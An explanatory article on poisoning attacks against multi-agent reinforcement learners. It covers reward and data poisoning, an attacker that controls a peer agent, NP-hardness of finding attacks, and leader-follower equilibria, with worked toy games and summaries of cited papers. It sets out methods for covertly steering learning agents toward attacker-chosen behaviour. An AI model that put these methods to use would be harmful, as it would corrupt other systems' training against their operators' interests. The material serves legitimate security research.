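# Attacking Several Learning Agents at Once by Anticipating Their Equilibrium

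## What changes when an attacker faces several learners

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Anyone who can tamper with the rewards or the program's environment can steer what it learns. Researchers call this a poisoning attack, and most of their work on it considers attacks on a single program. But when programs share an environment, as trading programs share a market and robots share a warehouse floor, each program's reward depends on what the others do. An attacker who wants to steer several of them therefore has to predict which combination of behaviours they will settle into.

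The learners are the programs under attack, and each adjusts its behaviour to earn more of its own reward. The attacker changes data, payoffs or one player's behaviour to make the learners adopt a target, which is a joint action or a joint policy (a rule that picks an action in every state). Attack cost measures how far the attacker departs from the original data, payoffs or default behaviour.

### One learner

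Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Without an attack, it settles on A. An attacker who wants it to choose B can raise B's payoff to 3 or lower A's to 0. Either option changes one payoff by 2 and leaves B ahead by 1. That lead is the margin, the minimum amount by which the target action's payoff must exceed the alternatives' for a learner to choose it reliably.

The two changes are the same size, but their costs differ greatly once the learner starts acting. An attacker that has raised B's payoff must alter what the learner receives every time it chooses B. An attacker that has lowered A's payoff does so only while the learner still tries A. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an offline cost, which adds up all the changes to the payoffs, from an online cost, which weights each change by how often the target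 behaviour encounters it.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the second idea. The attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards alone and looks for changes to the other rewards that make the target action better than every alternative, by some positive margin, in each state the target policy visits. If such changes exist, the attack works against any no-regret learner, meaning a learner whose average shortfall against its best fixed action in hindsight tends to zero. For example, if the total shortfall grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 100 units after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The learner loses at least the margin each time it departs from the target, so departures become rare. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs, so the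 total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds (it is sublinear).

Even here, an attack is not guaranteed to succeed. In the problems that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study, rewards are linear in a set of features, which ties the rewards of different actions together. If the rival action's single feature is twice the target action's, and the target's reward is 0.2, then the rival's is 0.4, and the attacker cannot lower the rival's reward without changing the target's. It could put the target ahead by making both rewards negative, but it would then have to alter the reward in every round in which the learner chose the target. Where no positive margin exists, the total change to the rewards that a successful attack requires grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

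### A second learner

Two learners play a game in which each chooses A or B, and the attacker wants both to choose B. Each cell below gives learner 1's payoff, then learner 2's.

| | Learner 2 plays A | Learner 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays A | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Learner 1 plays B | 0, 2 | 1, 1 (the attacker raises this to 3, 3) |

Before the attack, A is a dominant strategy for both learners, which means it is best whatever the other does. By playing A, learner 1 gets 3 rather than 0 when learner 2 plays A, and 2 rather than 1 when learner 2 plays B. The right-hand column is the one-learner problem above, and the attacker applies the same remedy for both learners at once, at a total offline cost of 4.

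That would be enough if learner 2 always played B, but learner 2 is also choosing. After the attack, each learner's best action depends on the other's. B is the best response to B, but A is still the best response to A. The joint action (B, B) is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone loses something, here 1 unit. But (A, A), which the attack did not change, is a strict equilibrium too, and a learner who deviates from it alone drops from 3 to 0. A learner who thought the other equally likely to play either action would expect 2.5 from A and 1.5 from B, and would stay with A.

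In a third equilibrium, each learner plays A a quarter of the time. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 2.25, so no learner gains or loses by changing its own strategy. This equilibrium is therefore not strict, and no equilibrium that uses randomness can be. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that if a player mixes several actions in equilibrium, each of them is a best response, whereas a strict equilibrium allows only one.

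So the attacker has to change the payoffs more if it wants to rule out (A, A). It can raise learner 1's payoff for playing B against A from 0 to 4, which brings the total change to 8. B is then dominant for learner 1, and learner 2's best response is also B. Making B dominant for learner 2 as well takes another 4, for a total of 12. This last version requires the largest change, but neither learner needs to predict what the other will do. The number of payoff comparisons it requires also grows fastest as learners are added. With two actions per learner, a strict equilibrium requires one comparison for each learner, while dominance requires one for each learner under every combination of the others' actions. For ten learners, that is 10 comparisons for a strict equilibrium and 5,120 for dominance.

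Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, give this multiplicity as the reason why results on one learner do not carry over directly. A single learner has an optimal policy, but several learners may have several very different equilibria, and the attacker wants its target to be the only one left. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, show that a strict equilibrium is always the unique Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game, which is a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. The game in the table above is not zero-sum, so it can have a second equilibrium alongside a strict one.

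McMahan and colleagues also aim for strictness in general games because it makes behaviour predictable, but they guarantee only that a rational player will follow a strict equilibrium if it believes the others will. Their game designer can create this belief by publishing the new game and recommending the target. An attacker who hopes to stay hidden can't reasonably do that, so the difference between the 4-unit attack and the 8-unit attack matters to it.

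A second learner does not always make the attacker's task harder. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two learners each choose action 1 or action 2. If the opponent plays 1, a learner receives 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. If the opponent plays 2, the learner receives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Action 1 is already dominant, so an attacker who wants both learners to play it doesn't need to change any rewards. An attacker who treated each learner as a separate one-learner problem would ignore the opponent's action and see only that action 1 earned 3 or 1 and action 2 earned 2 or 0. If 1s were common enough in the data for action 1, and 2s for action 2, then action 2 would look better and the attacker would change rewards unnecessarily.

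### Several states, and learning by trial

Most systems that an attacker might care about involve more than one decision. A Markov game has several states, and in each one the players' joint actions determine their rewards and the next state. In robot soccer, for example, the state is the positions of the robots and the ball, and the robots' combined moves determine who scores and where the ball goes next. The attacker's target then has to hold in each state, and changing rewards late in the game changes the value of earlier moves.

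Learners often start without knowing the payoffs and discover them by playing. For no-regret learners in a game, Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, gives the standard definition of the shortfall, or regret. Written in rewards, with $a_i^t$ for learner $i$'s action in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ for everyone else's, it is

$$R_i^T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t).$$

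The formula holds the other players' past actions fixed, but Wu points out that they would have reacted if learner $i$ had played differently. A learner can therefore have almost no regret even when the players could improve the situation by changing their behaviour together.

When every player learns in this way, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no player can gain by switching to one fixed action. One example in the attacked game above is a shared coin flip after which both learners play A on heads and B on tails. Following the coin earns each learner 3 per round, compared with 2.5 for always playing A and 1.5 for always playing B. So after the 4-unit attack, the attacker can predict only that the average play of no-regret learners will lie somewhere in a set that contains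 pure A, pure B and mixtures of the two. After the 8-unit attack, the set shrinks to the target alone, because learner 1 would regret every round in which it played A.

Wu lists two further complications that arise only with several learners. First, some equilibria are hard for the learners to compute or need coordination that they lack, so an attacker has to choose a target they can reach. Second, a game's only equilibrium can be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player must choose each move a third of the time. For a single learner, a random policy is never the only optimum. An attacker who wants random behaviour from several learners can make it their unique equilibrium, but cannot make it strict.

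### Three kinds of attacker

The forecast an attacker needs depends on what it can control. Some attackers control a player. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that runs one of two agents and changes its behaviour so that the other, the learner, finds the target policy best. The attacker can influence rewards only through that agent's play, and it tries to minimise the distance between the agent's new policy and its default one.

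A small example in the paper shows how that restriction limits the attacker. The attacker's agent plays a or b. The learner can play a or b, earning 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, or do nothing and earn a fixed amount r between 0 and 1. The attacker wants it to do nothing. However the attacker mixes a and b, one of them comes up at least half the time, so the learner can earn at least 0.5 on average by always playing that one. Doing nothing can therefore beat playing a or b by a margin ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε and the attacker randomises. An attacker who could change the rewards would simply raise r to 1 + ε.

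An outside attacker alters the learners' data or payoffs without playing the game itself. In Wu and colleagues' work on offline learning, the attacker rewrites a stored dataset before the learners see it. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker sits between the learners and their environment, observes the states, actions and rewards, and can replace the actions and rewards. Han and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the payoff table, but they do not model it as a player because it chooses a whole game and commits to it before anyone plays. The mathematics does not depend on motive, so a government that sets road tolls to spread traffic solves the same kind of problem as a saboteur.

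An attacker may also have access to only one learner's feedback. In *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) corrupt the payoffs that one learner observes and rely on the other learners' reactions to spread the disturbance through the group. In this setting, the attacker has to predict reactions it cannot influence directly.

The number of parties depends on whether the attacker controls one of the agents. If it controls one of two agents, only one learner remains, and the attacker needs to predict that learner's best response. If the attacker is outside the game, there are three parties, and it has to predict the equilibrium that the two learners reach as each pursues its own goals. Results on two-learner games are therefore relevant to the problem of several learners whenever the attacker is not one of the two.

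### Attacks on finished policies

All of this assumes that the learners are still learning. A test-time attack instead looks for situations in which a fixed policy performs badly. In the best-known version, which Mohammadi and colleagues credit to Adam Gleave and colleagues, the attacker controls an opponent and trains it against a fixed victim in a zero-sum game. Because the victim does not adapt, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen, Kim and Szabo, attacks the messages that trained agents send one another, using gradients to find the most vulnerable message, agent and moment. However many agents such a system contains, they do not adapt to the attack, so the attacker does not need to predict an equilibrium.

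An attacker who interferes with training needs to predict where the learners will end up. The attacker changes what the learners experience, the learners adjust to the change and to each other, and the attack's success depends on where that process ends. The attacker does not need to see inside the training process. In the setting of Mohammadi and colleagues, it is enough that the learner comes close to a best response.

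### The 2023 conjecture

Mohammadi and colleagues studied an attack on one learner and proved that even deciding whether it can succeed is NP-hard (no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP). In their conclusion, they write that with more than two agents, the attacker would have to reason about equilibrium behaviour, which makes the computation harder. But they also suggest that conflict between the agents' goals might work to the attacker's advantage and make the attack cheaper.

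This was a conjecture, and the paper contains no theorem about it and no experiment with a second learner. The idea is not obviously right. In a zero-sum game, raising the target's payoff for one learner lowers it for the other, so a change that makes the target more attractive to one makes it less attractive to the other. On the other hand, a strict equilibrium in such a game has no rival equilibria, and removing the rival accounted for 4 of the 8 units in the example above. A fair test would keep the target and the measure of attack effort fixed and vary only how far the learners' interests conflict. Without that comparison, an attack on learners in conflict could take little effort because of the attacker's access or the way effort is measured.

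## An attacker who controls one of the players

The conjecture about conflicting goals came from a problem that has only one learner. In that problem, the attacker controls the only other agent, which Mohammadi and colleagues call the learner's peer, and replaces its default policy during training. If the learner trains on stored data, the attacker can run the new policy during data collection.

Poisoning the learner's rewards directly is the more powerful attack when it is possible, and Wu and colleagues use it to make a target dominant for several learners. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that it often isn't, because many learners compute their rewards internally and complex environments are hard to alter. An attacker who owns one robot in a warehouse, however, can change how that robot behaves without any access to the others.

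### The optimisation problem

In each state $s$, the peer picks action $a_1$ with probability $\pi_1(s,a_1)$ and the learner picks $a_2$ with probability $\pi_2(s,a_2)$. Both actions affect the learner's reward $R_2(s,a_1,a_2)$ and the next state. The learner's return is its expected reward over time, where a reward one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much ($\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1):

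$$\rho_2^{\pi_1,\pi_2} = \sum_{s,a_1,a_2} \mu^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)\,\pi_1(s,a_1)\,\pi_2(s,a_2)\,R_2(s,a_1,a_2).$$

Here $\mu^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the two agents spend in state $s$. Once the peer's policy is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because it can average over the peer's actions. The attacker can therefore predict the learner's best response easily, but choosing the peer's policy is hard.

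With $\pi_1^0$ for the default policy and $\pi_2^\dagger$ for the target, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\pi_1}\ \mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1,\pi_1^0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_2^{\pi_1,\pi_2^\dagger}\ \ge\ \rho_2^{\pi_1,\pi_2}+\epsilon .$$

The constraint must hold for every deterministic policy $\pi_2$ that differs from the target in some state the target visits. The learner's actions in states it never reaches don't matter. The margin $\epsilon$ allows for an imperfect learner, which may settle on any deterministic policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. A less precise learner requires a larger margin, which makes the attack more demanding.

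The cost measures how far the peer's behaviour moves from its default:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1,\pi_1^0)=\Big(\sum_s\Big(\sum_{a_1}\big|\pi_1(s,a_1)-\pi_1^0(s,a_1)\big|\Big)^{p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

(The paper's definition swaps the exponents $p$ and $1/p$, but its upper bound requires this form.) A peer that shifts 0.3 of its probability from left to right in one state contributes 0.6 to the inner sum, because one probability falls by 0.3 and the other rises by 0.3. One state can contribute at most 2. With $p=1$ the cost adds up the changes across states, and as $p$ grows the largest change dominates. Every state has the same weight however often the agents visit it, so this is an offline cost in the sense of the previous section.

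### Why it is hard to tell whether an attack exists

The number of policies the target policy must beat grows exponentially with the number of states. With nine states and two actions, the learner has 512 deterministic policies. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that if the target policy visits every state whatever the peer does, the attacker only needs to compare it with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, that means nine comparisons. A similar result covers environments in which the agents never reach some states.

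So the attacker can quickly check whether a given peer policy works. Finding one that works is harder, because the peer's policy affects each comparison through both the reward the learner can expect in each state and how often the learner is in that state. This is the intuition behind the earlier NP-hardness result, which holds even if the attacker ignores cost.

Their proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into an attack. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, and a literal is either a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one literal true in every clause. The proof builds a game from any such problem:

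1. The game moves at random to one of the clauses.
2. The peer picks one of the clause's three literals, and the game moves to that literal.
3. If the literal is a plain variable $x$, the learner can collect $\gamma$ and stop, or continue to a state that holds the value of $x$. If the literal is "not $x$", the learner can stop with nothing or continue to the same value state.
4. In the value state, one of the peer's actions gives the learner more than 1, and the others give it less than 0.

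The attacker wants the learner to continue at every plain variable and to stop at every negated one. Infinite penalties rule out any other departure from the target. At $x$, the learner will continue only if it expects more than 1 in the value state, since that reward arrives one step later and must exceed the immediate $\gamma$ from stopping. At "not $x$", it will stop only if it expects less than 0 in the value state.

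The peer's policy depends only on the current state, so the peer behaves the same way in the value state of $x$ whichever literal the game came from. The learner therefore can't expect both more than 1 and less than 0 from that state, and a successful attacker never sends the game to $x$ from one clause and to "not $x$" from another. The attacker's choices pick one literal from each clause without contradiction, and setting those literals to true solves the 3-SAT problem. Conversely, any solution to the 3-SAT problem gives the attacker a working policy.

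With the clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z", the attacker can send both to z and reward the learner in z's value state. If it instead sent the first clause to x and the second to "not x", no behaviour in x's value state would produce the target at both clauses.

With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the game has only $m+3n+2$ states, so a fast general test for whether an attack is feasible would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many particular attacks may be easy to find. But it shows that the attacker's problem can be intractable even when there is only one learner, whose best response is easy to compute, and no equilibrium is involved. Having several followers adds a separate source of difficulty.

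In direct poisoning, by contrast, an attacker who can change rewards without limit can always force a target policy on a single learner. Mohammadi and colleagues note that this guarantee can fail when the rewards must stay within bounds or when the attacker can change only the transitions (the rules that determine the next state).

### When the peer cannot influence the next state

The problem becomes easy if the peer's actions affect the learner's rewards but not the next state, and the target visits every state. The time spent in each state then doesn't depend on the peer's policy, so each constraint is linear in that policy. Since the cost is convex, a standard solver can find the minimum-cost attack or show that none exists. The 3-SAT game is hard because the peer chooses the literal. If an outside rule chose it instead, the attacker would only have to check, for each variable separately,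 whether the game ever visits both $x$ and "not $x$".

Two bounds say how much an attack must cost and how much it can cost. Both start from the learner's temptation to leave the target while the peer still follows its default. Take the neighbour policy that chooses $a_2$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target. Write $g(s,a_2)$ for the amount by which its return exceeds the target's when the peer follows its default (a negative number if it falls short), and $w(s,a_2)$ for the discounted share of time it spends in $s$. The temptation, per visit to $s$, is

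$$\bar\chi_{\epsilon}(s,a_2)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s,a_2)+\epsilon}{w(s,a_2)}\right).$$

The formula applies to states that the target visits whatever the peer does, and the temptation counts as zero elsewhere. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives $\bar\chi_0$, the temptation without the margin. Every successful attack then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1,\pi_1^0)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\|\bar\chi_0\|_\infty}{\|R_2\|_\infty+\gamma\,\|V^{\pi_1^0,\pi_2^\dagger}\|_\infty},$$

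where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value and $V$ is the learner's expected future reward from each state under the default and the target. The reasoning is that the peer has limited leverage. If its action probabilities shift by a total of $d$ in a state, the learner's expected reward there shifts by at most $d$ times the largest reward, and its transition probabilities shift by at most $d$. A large temptation therefore requires a large shift, unless the rewards at stake are large too.

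The upper bound applies to the easy case above. Suppose the attacker has found the peer policy that puts the target furthest ahead of its closest neighbour, and that this lead is at least $\epsilon$. It can mix that policy with the default. Because returns are now linear in the peer's policy, the target's lead grows steadily as the attacker puts more weight on the new policy, and the attacker can stop as soon as the lead reaches $\epsilon$. This gives

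$$\mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1,\pi_1^0)\ \le\ 2\,\left\|\frac{\bar\chi_\epsilon}{\chi_2^*+\bar\chi_\epsilon}\right\|_\infty |S|^{1/p}.$$

The term $\chi_2^*$ is the amount by which the best available lead exceeds $\epsilon$, again per visit. The fraction is the weight the mixture needs, 2 is the largest possible change in one state, and $|S|$ is the number of states.

The matching game from the previous section shows how loose these bounds can be. The learner earns 1 for matching the peer's action, a or b, and $r$ for doing nothing. The peer plays a by default, and the attacker wants the learner to do nothing. Let $r$ be 0.7 and the margin 0.1. If the peer plays a with probability $q$, the learner expects $q$ from a and $1-q$ from b. Neither may exceed 0.6, so $q$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest change lowers $q$ from 1 to 0.6, which changes the probabilities of a and b by a total of 0.8.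 The lower bound is 0.15 and the upper bound is 1.6.

### Two ways to search for an attack

Since no efficient method can be expected to work in general, Mohammadi and colleagues propose two searches that may miss an attack even if one exists. Conservative policy search builds on the easy case. It calculates how often the agents visit each state under the current peer policy, treats those frequencies as constant, and solves the resulting convex problem. These frequencies are accurate only near the current policy, so the search changes each action probability by at most a small $\delta$ before recalculating them. It returns the policy with the lowest attack cost among those it found whose true margin is large enough. The search needs a full model of the environment and an estimate of the learner's $\epsilon$.

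Alternating policy updates works with neural networks and doesn't need that model. In each cycle, the attacker trains a simulated learner against the current peer policy. It then adjusts the peer to reduce the sum of the peer's departure from its default and $\lambda$ times the amount by which the simulated learner's return exceeds the target's. The simulated learner gets five times as many training episodes per cycle as the peer, so that it stays close to a best response.

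### What the experiments found

The experiments use four small simulated environments.

| Environment | Peer's default | Target for the learner | Simple attack for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always goes left | Go right in every state | Peer always goes right |
| Inventory | Demands 0 to 9 items at random | Restock to 7 items | Peer always demands 7 |
| 1D Push | Moves to the goal and stays | Stop just short of the goal | Peer moves to the target area |
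| 2D Push | Moves to the goal and stays | Keep about 3 units from the goal | Peer stays equally far from the learner and the goal |

In Navigation, which has nine states, the learner earns 5 for matching the peer's direction and loses 5 for a mismatch. Some states give extra reward, and one gives 50. In Inventory, the learner manages a warehouse that holds up to nine items, and the attacker controls the customers. The learner earns 10 per item sold, pays to buy and store stock, and sells nothing if demand exceeds supply.

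Mohammadi and colleagues ran conservative policy search in both environments and compared it with the simple attacks and with two variants, one that ignored cost and one that took large steps ($\delta=1$ rather than 0.01). They varied the learner's imprecision, with $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.09 in Navigation and from 0.1 to 0.9 in Inventory, and the attacker's influence, by having the peer follow its default part of the time. The full method found attacks with much lower cost than the alternatives did. The target was harder to force when the learner was less precise or the attacker less influential. Large steps caused particular trouble in Inventory, where some states may go unvisited and the search often depended critically on $\epsilon$ and on the attacker's influence.

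The plots show an infinite cost where a method found no attack. An attack may still have existed in these cases, since changing $\lambda$ or $\delta$ also changed how often the search succeeded. On a laptop, 200 iterations of the search took about 8 seconds for Navigation and about 90 seconds for Inventory.

The Push environments have continuous positions, so they require the neural method. In 1D Push, both agents move along a line and the learner can't pass the peer, so the peer can block it. In 2D Push, the learner can walk around the peer but pays a penalty for coming too close. For each setting of $\lambda$, the researchers trained five attacking policies and then five new learners against each. They measured how far the peer departed from its default and how far the learner's action probabilities were from the target's. Both measures are averages over the states the agents visited, unlike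 the cost in the theorems.

At larger values of $\lambda$, alternating updates came closer to the target than the simple attacks and had lower costs, except in 1D Push, where moving to the target area had about the same cost. Most altered versions of the method had similar costs to alternating updates but came less close to the target. One version, in which the attacker trained against a random, unchanging learner, did just as well in 2D Push but not in 1D Push. In Navigation, alternating updates had no clear advantage over the other methods.

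In 2D Push, the attack also succeeded only partly when measured state by state, with the learners' action probabilities remaining more than half the maximum distance from the target policy's. But at larger $\lambda$, their average distance from the goal was almost the same as under the target policy, which may be all an attacker cares about. Increasing the penalty for coming close to the peer made the attack more accurate and reduced the effort it required, because the learner's reward then depended more on where the peer stood.

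These results show that the attack can work without a theoretical guarantee, but the evidence is limited. The researchers built or adapted all four environments, and no earlier method fit the problem closely enough for a comparison.

### Adding a rival or an ally

The matching game is small enough to show what a second learner could change. The three-agent versions below are invented illustrations and do not come from the paper. They keep the same target and cost measure and vary only the third agent's interests.

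Suppose a rival joins the game and guards either a or b. Guarding an action cancels whatever the learner would earn by matching the peer there. The rival earns 1 for guarding a and 0 for guarding b, so guarding a is dominant. If the peer plays a, the learner earns 0 from a because the rival cancels the payoff, and 0 from b because b doesn't match the peer's action. Doing nothing is then best by the required margin $\epsilon$ whenever $r$ is at least $\epsilon$. With a margin of 0.1, the threshold for $r$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the peer no longer has to randomise.

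The rival's effect on the attack's cost depends on the peer's default. If the default is a, the attack costs nothing, because the rival has already driven the learner to inaction. If the default is b, the attacker has to move the peer towards a until the learner expects no more than $r-\epsilon$ from b. At $r=0.7$ this costs 0.8, the same as without the rival. So the rival always widens the range of $r$ for which an attack is possible, but it lowers the cost only when the default is a.

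The learner can be led to the target, doing nothing, even if the rival has no fixed reward for guarding a. Suppose instead that the rival gains exactly what the learner loses, and that the peer plays a. If the learner chose a, the rival would guard it and the learner would get 0, so in every equilibrium the learner does nothing, for any $r$ between 0 and 1. But the rival then gains nothing by guarding a rather than b, and it may guard a just often enough to leave the learner indifferent between choosing a and doing nothing. The learner's preference for doing nothing therefore has no reliable margin.

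In another version of the game, an ally replaces the rival. The ally also plays a or b and receives the same payoff as the learner. If the learner plays a or b, both earn 1 when at least one of them matches the peer. If the learner does nothing, both earn $r$. The learner and ally can cover both actions between them, and the attacker does best to have the peer play each action half the time. Even if the ally also plays each action half the time, at least one of the two matches the peer in three cases out of four, so the learner expects 0.75 from either action. Any other mixture by the peer or the ally gives the learner at least 0.75 from one of its actions, so the learner does nothing in equilibrium only if $r$ is at least 0.75.

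Even above that threshold, the attacker can't make inaction the only equilibrium. If the learner plays a and the ally plays b, they always earn 1, and for any $r$ below 1 neither can do better by changing its action. The attack would therefore depend on the two failing to coordinate.

| Third agent | Smallest $r$ for inaction (margin 0.1) | Cost at $r=0.7$, default a | Cost at $r=0.7$, default b |
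|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rival that gains by guarding a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ally with the same payoff | 0.85, and never as the only equilibrium | Impossible | Impossible |

In this game, conflict helps the attacker and shared interest hinders it, as the 2023 conjecture suggests. But the result depends on which payoff the rival gains by cancelling. If it gained by cancelling the payoff for doing nothing, the learner would get 0 for inaction and at least 0.5 for the better of a and b, so the attacker could never reach its target. The example therefore shows only that conflict sometimes helps the attacker.

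### Has anyone extended the attack?

A non-exhaustive search found no later paper that directly extends this attack to a setting where the attacker runs one agent while at least two others learn. *One4All* (2023), cited in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), may be such a paper, since its title refers to manipulating one agent in order to poison. A gap is still plausible, because *Poisoning the Well* (2023) describes attacks on groups of learners as largely overlooked.

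Some later attackers also act as players, but each faces a single opponent. In *Inception* (2024), the attacker fakes its own preferences so that the victim responds to the fake ones. This can work where reward poisoning can't, because a victim usually knows its own preferences but not its opponent's. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) trains an agent to lose as quickly as possible and so reward its opponent. In a boxing game, the agent moves its head into the opponent's fist, and in Surround, it steers into the nearest wall. To make the agent effective against different opponents, the researchers trained it against ten other agents that tried to minimise their own rewards.

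Other papers study attacks involving more agents, but their results don't show how the effort needed to steer a group changes as more learners join it. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) is a test-time attack on deployed multi-agent systems. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) varies the number of agents on the attacker's side. Several attacking agents did better than one on all three maps tested, although using more could make the attack easier to detect.

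The previous section introduced attacks on several learners during training, such as those in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* and in the work of Yao and colleagues. These attacks don't work through a player that the attacker controls.

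## A leader with several followers: how hard the forecast is

Few poisoning papers study an attacker who plays against several learners at once, but game theorists have studied a similar problem, the leader-follower game. In this game, a leader commits to a strategy, and the followers observe it and respond. Here the attacker is the leader and the learners are the followers. A leader usually wants the highest payoff for itself, while the attacker in the previous section wanted to bring about a particular target with the least departure from its default behaviour. That attacker fits the same framework if its payoff is high when the followers play the target and falls as the departure grows.

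### One follower

*Inception*, a paper on attackers who fake their preferences, contains a game small enough to solve by hand. Each cell of the payoff table gives the attacker's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays U | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays L | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Attacker plays R | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the attacker and the follower choose at the same time, the attacker gets nothing in equilibrium. It gains only when it plays L and the follower plays U, but a follower who expects L plays D.

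Now suppose the attacker can commit to playing L with probability $p$. The follower then expects $1-p$ from U and $p$ from D. To get the follower to play U, the attacker maximises $5p$ subject to $1-p \ge p$, which gives $p=0.5$ and a payoff of 2.5. To get D, the attacker needs $p \ge 0.5$ and earns 0 for every such $p$. The attacker therefore commits to playing L half the time.

The same method works with more actions. For each follower action $b$, the leader solves

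$$\max_x \sum_a x(a)\,U_L(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(a)\big[U_F(a,b)-U_F(a,b')\big]\ge 0\ \text{ for every } b',$$

where $x(a)$ is the probability of leader action $a$, and $U_L$ and $U_F$ are the two players' payoffs. The constraint makes $b$ a best response. The objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The leader solves one program per follower action and keeps the best answer. The method comes from Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006), and Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, use it as their starting point.

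The answer of 2.5 assumes that the follower picks U at $p=0.5$, where it is indifferent between U and D. A leader who fears that the follower will pick D can commit to $p=0.49$ and earn 2.45. Moving $p$ closer to 0.5 brings the payoff closer to 2.5, but never all the way. With one follower this matters little, and computing the limit still takes only polynomial time.

### Two followers

Once the leader commits to a strategy, two followers play a game with each other that may have several Nash equilibria. An optimistic leader assumes the followers will play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, and a pessimistic leader assumes they will play the worst one. These two assumptions give the range of payoffs the leader could receive, but Coniglio and colleagues don't claim that real followers would agree on either equilibrium.

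One of their examples shows how far apart the two can be. The leader plays Y with probability $\rho$ and X otherwise. Both followers always receive the same payoff.

| | Follower 2 plays A | Follower 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 1 plays A | Followers $1-\rho$ each, leader 0 | Followers 2 each, leader $5+5\rho$ |
| Follower 1 plays B | Followers 0.5 each, leader 1 | Followers $1-\rho$ each, leader 0 |

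The leader wants (A, B), where follower 1 plays A and follower 2 plays B. This is an equilibrium for every $\rho$, so an optimistic leader always plays Y and expects 10. But once $\rho$ reaches 0.5, (B, A) becomes an equilibrium too. Each follower earns only 0.5 there, but a follower who switches actions alone gets $1-\rho$, which is no better. The leader would receive 1 if the followers played (B, A).

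A pessimistic leader therefore keeps $\rho$ just below 0.5. Below that value, A is dominant for follower 1 and B is dominant for follower 2. The bad equilibrium appears at exactly 0.5, so the leader's payoff can approach 7.5, out of a possible 10, but not reach it. To make each follower prefer its part of the target by at least 0.1 in every case, the leader must lower $\rho$ to 0.4, which reduces its payoff to 7.

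Coniglio and colleagues also show that an optimistic leader can end up with less than a cautious one. In another of their games, one equilibrium exists for every $\rho$ and gives the leader a payoff of $1+99\rho$ (taking their free parameter to be 100). A second exists only at $\rho=0.5$ and gives the leader 200. The optimistic leader commits to 0.5 and hopes for 200. If its actual probabilities are even slightly off, the second equilibrium disappears and the leader gets about 50. A cautious leader would have chosen $\rho=1$ and received 100. An attacker who estimates the payoffs from data will always be slightly off, so it can't safely aim for an equilibrium that exists only at a single point.

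### What is hard to compute

*Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) studies followers who may randomise. Coniglio and colleagues then asked whether the problem becomes easier if each follower picks a single action. The table combines their results, which all assume that P does not equal NP.

| Followers | Leader assumes the best equilibrium | Leader assumes the worst equilibrium |
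|---|---|---|
| One | Efficient | Efficient |
| Two, no randomising | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Three or more, no randomising | Efficient | NP-hard, no useful approximation |
| Two or more, randomising allowed | NP-hard, no useful approximation | NP-hard, no useful approximation |

"No useful approximation" means that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a payoff within any factor that is polynomial in the size of the game. (The technical statement is that the problem is not in Poly-APX.)

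The efficient entries for several followers directly extend the one-follower method. The leader solves one linear program for each joint action of the followers. The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of followers. If each follower has ten actions, two followers require 100 programs and six require a million.

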